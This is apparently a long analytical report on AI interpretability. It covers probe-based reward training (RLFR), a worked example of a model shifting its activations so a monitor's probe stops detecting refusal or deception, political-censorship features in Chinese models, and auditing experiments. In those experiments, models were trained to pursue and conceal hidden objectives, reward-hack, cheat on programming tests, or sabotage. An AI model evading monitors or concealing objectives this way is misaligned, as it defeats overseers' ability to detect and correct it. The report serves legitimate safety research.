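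1. Gemma answered questions from a collection of about 20,000 that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims that someone could check and used web search to decide which were false.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate, from Gemma's activations, whether each claim was false.
3. When the second probe put the chance of an error above a threshold (70% in the tests), Gemma had to reconsider. It could keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
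4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error.
5. These estimates became the main part of the reward, and 360 steps of reinforcement learning made highly rewarded responses more likely.

In one example, Gemma wrote that the young Grace Kelly had put on plays at a family estate called Kylemore Manor. It then corrected itself, writing that no such estate existed and that she had trained at an academy in New York.

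The probes learned only whether a response dealt with the error, so the researchers multiplied their score by two others:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judged legibility and relevance by reading the text. Suppose the model writes three corrections of the same claim, all legible and relevant, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training favours the first and slightly favours the second. If the first is illegible, its reward falls to 0 and the average to 0.2, so training favours only the second.

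Goodfire's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on the monitor that runs alongside the model. The table breaks down the reduction by source, in percentage points.

| Set-up | The model makes fewer errors unaided | Corrections in the text improve what follows | Individual claims put right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitor | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
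| Trained model, corrections kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would see only 10% fewer hallucinations. The monitor achieved more than half of the full reduction without reinforcement learning, mainly because a model that has just corrected itself becomes more careful and is less likely to build on the error. The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model failed to deal with 42% of the claims it caught.

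The cost saving was much larger. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

### Better products from unused information

A model that makes fewer false statements is both safer and a better product. Other people later used the finding about induction heads to design architectures, whereas the probe in RLFR is part of the training procedure. The improvement is the purpose of the work, so "capability externality" is the wrong term for it.

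The technique did not make Gemma more capable in general. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall of two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Nor did the model avoid errors by saying less, since it made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after training. (With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.)

The more important result for capability is that Gemma's activations contained information the model did not use when it wrote. In a separate test, the untrained model produced 256 possible responses to each false claim. Using the probes to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the research, suggests that existing training may reward fluent, confident answers, or that the part of a model that checks facts may be poorly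 connected to the part that states them. A developer who can read this information can train the model to act on it. Many other qualities that customers want are also expensive to check, and Goodfire expects the method to work for some of them.

That is still uncertain. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an attempt to guide a simulated robot with a reward based on sparse autoencoder features. The features correlated with success, and the researchers could easily select actions with a much higher internal reward, but doing so did not make the robot succeed more often.

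A rival could copy RLFR from the published paper if it had a model whose activations it could read, a set of questions and a good grader. A leading Chinese laboratory has all three. The factor of 90 applies only to grading, so it can't be compared with the savings in training compute from designs like Hyena. But a laboratory short of computing power would benefit from grading that uses less of it.

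### Training against a monitor

The main objection to RLFR is that it may make the probes it relies on less reliable. A model can score better on a probe by changing its behaviour, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour.

The earlier refusal probe, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, shows how the second could happen. It gives the activation (1, 3) a 73% chance of refusal. If a developer penalises high readings and lets training adjust the model through the probe, the model could move its refusal signal to another direction, (0.8, −0.6), so that the activation becomes (2.4, −1.8). The probe's weighted sum is then 0.6 × 2.4 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0, and its output falls to 12%. If later layers learn to read the new direction, the model still refuses as before, but the probe is useless. This would be a nuisance for refusal, but if the probe were meant to detect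 deception, its low readings would falsely reassure the developer that the model wasn't deceptive.

Goodfire tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the text that the trained model writes, and the probes read the copy's activations. Training cannot alter those activations directly, so the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text.

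The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probes. Prasad and colleagues show one failed correction that received a reward of 0.785, and reinforcement learning tends to find and repeat such mistakes. Gemini also found fewer hallucinations after training, which suggests that misleading the probes was not the main effect. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so an error it made in both the labels and the final grades would go unnoticed.

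Goodfire replies that in its experiment behaviour was far easier to change than representations. When the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, the resulting corrections were about equally good. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run of 360 steps on a fairly small model, and Goodfire calls it only a first data point. A longer run with a probe for deception might end differently, particularly if the developer dropped the frozen copy.

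McGrath has compared interpretability to a test set, the questions developers keep out of training so that the score is informative. On that view, a developer can train with some probes as long as it keeps others for checking the model. Outsiders who want to rely on a probe then need to know whether the developer has trained against it or something similar.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI presents the programme as independent evaluation of its models and safeguards.

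Goodfire's role is closer to development. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes the main objective of the work, which uses Goodfire's own platform, as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research has a more conventional role as an assessor and will publish two reports on whether models might work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

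Safety researchers criticise the programme on other grounds. They told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Goodfire thus sells the same skill to build models and to check them. An assessor that helps debug a training run may learn things an outsider would miss, but it also gains an interest in the result, since a bad report on the finished model would reflect on its own work. For much the same reason, American law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. OpenAI's rules for assessors include a section on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Goodfire has an unusual number of possible conflicts. One of OpenAI's main competitors has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI considered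 buying it only months earlier.

Yet OpenAI gave the company access, so a supplier with ties to a competitor can apparently work on a leading laboratory's training runs if both sides agree on what it may see and publish. American companies share a legal system and can enforce such an agreement in court. A Chinese and an American laboratory that hired the same supplier would have much less legal recourse if the supplier passed one client's secrets to the other.

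### Commercial and national advantage

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, wrote in the April 2025 essay defending chip controls that his company would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan is an obvious customer. Amodei added that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He was encouraging a race because he assumed everyone would be safer if more companies joined it.

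*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, applies a similar argument to the United States. It argues that generals and officials will not use systems they cannot trust for important work, so the country that understands its models best can deploy them sooner and with more confidence. It therefore urges the United States to "maintain a lead on AI interpretability" and warns that the government may otherwise have to choose between falling behind and deploying powerful systems that nobody understands.

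The memo recommends that the federal government fund research, favour interpretable systems in its purchasing, and have agencies sign agreements with interpretability organisations to find and fix weaknesses in AI for national security. It also suggests that agencies act as first customers for interpretability platforms, which would suit a company like Goodfire. The purchasing rule would require ranking systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo concedes nobody can yet do.

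The White House took up part of this argument in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan includes an item on interpretability, control and robustness, and justifies the research on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It calls for a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and for the research to be a priority in the federal research plan. The aim is for the United States to make fuller use of AI, above all in national security, and the plan does not make a lead in interpretability a goal in its own right.

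These documents weaken the case for calling the field pre-competitive, but they do not call for secrecy. An American agency could follow all of the memo's recommendations and still publish every result and collaborate with foreign researchers. The military purpose is a harder problem for cooperation. RAND worries that a safety measure encourages its recipient to take more risks, and that worry becomes more concrete when the research's sponsors want to use AI in more dangerous settings.

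### What competitors still publish

Companies have so far kept publishing interpretability research despite the commercial incentive to keep it secret. Goodfire published RLFR, a technique one would expect a company to guard. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model earns its reward by cheating, and comes with a full paper. Two months later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) released a public atlas for looking up neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Anthropic published its own work on neurons within two weeks. Google DeepMind gives away its Gemma Scope dictionaries. Goodfire has also studied a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

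Goodfire depends on this openness. RLFR required a Google model with public weights. Ai2, a non-profit institute, reports that Goodfire used Ai2's fully open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, which an outsider cannot do when the developer keeps the data secret.

Publishing can also be good for business. During OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Anyone can read Cammarata's long essay on neurons for free, so the billions OpenAI was considering spending were presumably for the people who could do the next piece of work and for their tools.

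This pattern may not last. Goodfire says it is developing more ambitious ways to guide training, which would turn plain-language instructions into targeted changes to a model's weights. If these methods work, they will be worth far more than a reduction in one model's hallucinations, and investors may object to giving them away.

Under antitrust law, as under export rules, publishing a method to everyone is simpler than sharing it privately with one competitor. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter American laboratories from cooperating on safety, and lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the concerns. The more commercially valuable interpretability is, the more private sharing of methods could look like an exchange of that kind.

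Training techniques such as RLFR are therefore no longer pre-competitive, even when a company publishes them. A government should expect a rival to use them to improve its products. Findings about where safety methods fail, by contrast, do not make a developer's models more capable. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, which every developer who relies on those methods needs to know.

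Monitors fall in between, because a probe that detects cheating can also serve as a reward. Competitors can share the method and test examples, and each can then build its own probes and keep some of them out of model training. They could also tell each other which kinds of internal signal they have trained against. That would reveal something about how they train, but without it a rival's clean result on a deception probe is hard to interpret.

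## Reading DeepSeek and Qwen from outside China

Researchers outside China have examined the internals of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They didn't need either company's consent, because a company that releases a model can't stop rivals from studying it, even if it keeps its training methods secret. The researchers found directions and features connected with political censorship, which Chinese developers might have preferred to keep private. But anyone who asked these models about Tiananmen Square could already see that they avoided some subjects, so the value of this work depends on what it added to ordinary testing.

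### Skipped reasoning on political questions

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate its own much larger model, R1. Like R1, they normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave each model 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 questions they expected the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to object to. They counted how often the model refused and how often it left its reasoning empty.

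| Weights in the model | Harmful requests: refused | Harmful requests: no reasoning | Political questions: refused | Political questions: no reasoning | Political questions: no reasoning, but no refusal either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7% | 2% | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 5% | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 3% | 44% | 75% | 33% |

For harmless requests, none of these rates exceeded 3%. The last column shows that in a third or more of cases, the model answered a political question straight away, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans call this pattern "thought suppression", and a count of refusals would miss it.

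The figures don't show how the models handle political questions in general. One of the two sets of questions was based on what an earlier Qwen model had refused to answer, and the other on what its compilers thought Chinese models would censor. Questions chosen this way are a poor basis for Cyberey and Evans's suggestion that the developer seems to care more about political sensitivity than about safety.

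So far, all of this was visible in the models' text. The researchers then looked inside the model with 7 billion weights. For each prompt they calculated the probability that the model would end its reasoning at once, minus the probability that it would start to reason. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. By comparing activations for prompts with high and low scores, they found a direction v that separates them. The position of a new prompt along this direction is

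position = (h − h₀) · v

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token and h₀ is the average for prompts on which the model was undecided. If h = (4, 5), h₀ = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the position is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This position correlated strongly with the score, and the political questions had the highest average. An observer can therefore estimate whether the model will skip its reasoning before it has written a word.

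When Cyberey and Evans steered the model with this direction, it explained why the events at Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject in China. The model already had this knowledge, which is hard to establish from a refusal alone. Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that others could use the technique to strengthen censorship or get help with crimes, but argue that knowledge of it is better published openly than restricted to companies and governments.

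They had used a similar method to find a refusal direction in eight other models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and earlier versions of Qwen. Models from outside China therefore share the internal mechanism, even if the subjects that trigger it are specific to Chinese models.

### Comparing two models feature by feature

Models of different designs are harder to compare directly, because their activations can differ in length and numbers in the same position are unrelated. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved this by giving both models the same text. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong did the research as an Anthropic fellow. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen3.

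1. They ran both models on the same text and recorded activations from a middle layer. Where one model treated "1989" as a single token and the other split it into "198" and "9", they matched the whole number and used the activation at its last token. In total they collected 100 million matched pairs.
2. They trained a crosscoder on these pairs. This is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models, in which a feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model.
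3. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and let the two models share the rest. Without this step, training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both activations reduces two errors at once.
4. Anthropic's model Claude named the features from the texts on which they were strongest, and flagged any that might involve censorship, bias, deception or other harm.
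5. They steered each model with the flagged features to see whether its behaviour changed as the names suggested.

Suppose that Qwen's activations have two numbers and Llama's have three. A shared feature for China has the direction (1, 0) in Qwen and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in Llama. A feature reserved for Qwen, which represents the official line, has the direction (0, 1). On some sentence the two features have strengths of 2 and 3. The crosscoder then rebuilds the activations like this:

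Qwen: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

Llama: 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.2, 1.6)

The feature for the official line contributes nothing to Llama. In an ordinary crosscoder, researchers have to judge this afterwards from the lengths of a feature's two directions:

R = length in Llama / (length in Llama + length in Qwen)

A fully shared feature has R = 0.5, and one found only in Llama has R = 1. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder for comparison, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89. Their directions were about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen, but their length in Qwen never shrank to zero.

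### Party alignment and American exceptionalism

Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of the features reserved for Qwen "CCP alignment". Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up produced something like propaganda, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. They also found narrower features for China's official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and its lending to poorer countries. The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment feature as well.

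Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission. Steering the model with this feature turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested each of the two main political features on 30 questions, with Claude grading the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also translated each feature into the other model, using a separately trained conversion between the two, but it didn't produce similar behaviour there. This is good evidence that the features are specific to one model. Llama may still have learned about the CCP's positions, even if it has no equivalent direction for them.

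The Qwen feature is better evidence of bias than the Llama feature. Qwen refused to answer the question about Tiananmen Square before anyone steered it, so its feature helps explain something users encounter. Llama's answer was balanced until the researchers intervened, and a model trained on a great deal of American writing could easily contain a direction for American exceptionalism that seldom affects its answers.

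Earlier work on censored topics had led the researchers to expect political features, but they did not expect to find a feature in gpt-oss that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. This finding shows the purpose of the method better than the political features do, since a list of test questions reveals only the problems its writers thought of.

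Researchers took a direction for flattery from Llama, converted it through features the two models share, and used it to steer Qwen, which became flattering in much the same way. A government that withholds a direction found in one model may therefore achieve little if a rival can convert a similar direction from another.

Many universities could get the chips needed for this work. Recording the activations for one comparison took three Nvidia H100 chips about a day, and training the crosscoder took one chip another day, for a total of roughly 96 chip-hours. Naming the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude. A group in China would probably have to use another model because Anthropic restricts Chinese customers.

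### Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

The Chinese models in these two studies had at most 32 billion weights. Goodfire worked on the full R1, which has 671 billion. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the company describes training two sparse autoencoders, one on a general collection of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. It released both. It found features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another.

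Two results surprised Goodfire's researchers. First, steering failed when they applied it from the start of R1's reasoning, and worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and attention sinks appeared near the end of this opening instead of at the beginning. Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt. Second, when the researchers steered some features too strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. If other reasoning models do the same, a developer who uses steering to suppress dishonesty might find that the model compensates for the change.

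Goodfire's work is closer to the dispute about capabilities than to the one about censorship, which it did not look for. One of the features it found made R1 answer more quickly. This would save computing if the answers stayed as good, but Goodfire had not yet studied such effects systematically. The company also published databases of the texts on which each feature is strongest, because few outsiders can run a model this large. DeepSeek can use this work too, so American research on a Chinese model may help its developer.

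Researchers in other countries can study Chinese models too. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues at Russian institutes, uses sparse autoencoders to study the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

### What tests of behaviour show

The US government has mostly tested how Chinese models behave. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. The most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

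TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading CCP talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A government can't learn from a feature's strength how often users get a slanted answer, or in which language.

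CAISI, though, tested only for the political slant it expected. It scored answers against CCP positions, so it could not have found American exceptionalism. CAISI is also in an awkward position to judge Chinese models, because it is part of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates.

Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since a model may refuse a political request because it detects manipulation or because it avoids the subject. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) addresses this by comparing topics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about benign political claims but only 18% of those about claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, the drop was less than 10 percentage points. A well-chosen comparison can therefore do much to identify the cause of a refusal without access to weights, if the testers already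 suspect the topic.

CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models concentrate on capability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. For a government worried about cyberattacks, these results were probably more useful than any feature in the dictionaries, and the tests didn't require white-box access.

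Internal analysis of censorship mostly explained behaviour that tests had already exposed. It added evidence that a model contained information it withheld from users, a way to predict suppressed reasoning, and clues about when developers had introduced the censorship. The clues come from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), in which researchers trained a base version of Qwen2.5, which has not learned to follow instructions, to reproduce the finished version's activations on harmless text. The activations also matched on other subjects, but diverged on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure produced no such divergence in Llama 2. This suggests that much of Qwen's sensitivity to these questions came from the later stages of training.

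A joint report by the chairs of two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a good reason to study the models' internals, but such differences are also the hardest kind to rule out through internal analysis.

### The limits of analysis without consent

The released model may not be the one people use, because the developer can add controls that the weights don't contain. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers monitor the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite an answer on a sensitive subject. An analysis of R1's weights would miss these filters.

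It would not miss all of the censorship, though. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship carries over to models trained to imitate it, which suggests that much of it is in the weights. Outsiders can separate the two layers by asking the same questions of the official service and of a copy they run themselves. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, so its results describe the released model. Neither kind of test can show that the developer hasn't changed the official service since the test.

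Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder three times with the same proportion of reserved features and different random starting values. The CCP alignment feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. If each run has an independent two-in-three chance of finding a feature, all three will miss it about 4% of the time (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). Estimating that chance requires having found the feature at least once, so nobody can do it for a feature that every run has missed. The crosscoder also left 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a mechanism in that portion would not appear in its dictionary.

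Most features that the method assigns to one model don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend it for preliminary screening, followed by other tests. An intelligence agency that treated every Qwen-only feature as suspicious would waste most of its time, and a diplomat who presented the raw list to Chinese officials would quickly lose credibility.

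The names of features are interpretations. In the Llama comparison, Claude proposed the names, flagged worrying features and graded the effects of steering. The researchers checked some of the grades, but a mistaken idea of what counts as propaganda could still affect several steps at once. Claude described one gpt-oss feature as a general "OpenAI" feature, but steering with it made the model insist it was ChatGPT. A Chinese analyst might call a feature "official position" when an American would call it "CCP alignment". They could agree on which texts activate the feature and how steering changes the output, and still disagree about whether it is a fault. Cyberey and Evans similarly write that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values.

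Features do not reveal the training data either. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the political features came from deliberate training or from patterns in the training text. Comparing Qwen's base and finished versions narrows down the training stage but cannot show who decided what. Responsibility is even harder to assign for the models that Cyberey and Evans studied, because DeepSeek trained them starting from Alibaba's models.

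### Who can inspect whom

Chinese researchers can do the same with American open-weight models. Fudan University's Llama Scope dictionaries already cover Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a Chinese team could search them for political features. Jiralerspong and Bricken published their code, so the team could also repeat their comparison and decide which features it considers worrying.

American researchers have better access to their rival's leading models, however, than Chinese researchers do. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable models and describes their systems as open-weight. The strongest American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. American researchers can therefore look inside models close to China's best, while Chinese researchers can look inside only the American models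 that companies choose to release. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

This gives the United States less reason to offer something in return for access to Chinese models. China would gain more from a mutual inspection agreement, and American companies would have more to lose, since outsiders have not yet seen their best models.

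Researchers who have permission to examine a model also need enough chips to run it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one H100. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 5.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 70 such chips, and training a dictionary would require more. Compressed weights would need less memory, but only well-equipped laboratories could study the whole model. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026) lists Moonshot's technical report and training infrastructure as part of the release, and other researchers may find these easier to use than the weights.

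China could also end this access. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts think Beijing may soon change its rules as Chinese models approach the frontier. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai has already temporarily withheld the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. If Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed, American researchers would be left with older ones and would need permission to look inside newer ones.

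## Finding a hidden objective: experiments that test interpretability audits

Nobody outside Alibaba can be sure what Qwen contains, so an analyst who finds no suspicious feature in it can't tell whether the model is clean or the search missed something. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In these experiments, interpretability has sometimes uncovered flaws that other methods missed, but searching the training data or questioning the model has often worked as well or better.

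### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so that people don't have to read them all. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model can learn to produce such answers whether or not they help anyone.

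Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training:

1. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that included invented documents about a study from Oxford University. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
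2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, auditors had to discover the model's hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in an unlikely recipe, was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools, reports that four teams tried without knowing the answer and three succeeded.

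Sparse autoencoders deserve less credit than they first seemed to. In an online discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, had turned out to be a good alternative in the game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had thought.

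### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replay it as often as researchers like. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Even four independent agents would include at least one winner about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), so pooling so many probably lost some correct answers. Real auditors face the same difficulty, because nobody can tell them which suspicion is right.

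Interpretability and semantic search were both key to the agents' success, but the two were not really independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. They worry that an autoencoder trained on the model's data may be little more than a complicated way of searching that data.

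In 2026 they replayed the game with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. This time they trained these and the sparse autoencoder only on general text.

| Data the agents could search | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents found the objective, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved | No reliable help |
| First stage only, including the invented study | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable help |
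| Both stages | Agents won more often | No reliable help |

Agents that could search everything did worse than agents that could search only the first stage. The agents with full access assumed the fault lay in the second stage and spent most of their time looking there.

The success without training data is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to audit a rival's model, but it depended on knowing which layer to read. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to try many layers.

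Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and run. Most of the training for one, on a Google model with 27 billion weights, took 16 chips a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of text, and some of that text would make false claims about what the conversation contained.

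### AuditBench

One planted objective is a narrow basis for judging a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave each of their copies of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most answers, while others appear only in particular circumstances, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

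Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also taught concealment in two ways, either training the model to imitate evasive answers or doing this and penalising confessions as well. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training, and on about 2% after training that penalised confessions.

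An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total. The agent could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | White-box? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, without chat formatting | No | 58.0% |
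| Having the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied inputs, and without it the same techniques were no better than chat. They don't require the weights, but they need more control than a chat window gives, so the developer of a closed model could refuse to allow them too.

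White-box tools did best on the easiest models. The next table shows the five tools' average effect on the success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

| How researchers implanted the behaviour | Model imitated evasive answers | Model was also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Almost no change | −3.8 |

A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent saw useful evidence but did not recognise its significance. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

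Chat alone exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, because its features pointed to AI governance, but forcing the first words of the answer worked in 15. Having the model write the user's messages helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find this favouritism.

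Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly weak investigator by the standards of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues write that the way researchers set up a tool for the agent may matter less as agents become more capable.

The scoring suits research better than diplomacy. An agent could win with nine wrong guesses and one right one, and all 56 models had something to find. An inspector who accused a rival of ten faults, nine of them imaginary, would lose the rival's cooperation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this was an easier case than the auditing game.

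### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Some doubts about sparse autoencoders come from tests that involve no hidden objective. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests using the activations of a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that included unfamiliar tricks for disguising a request.

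An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

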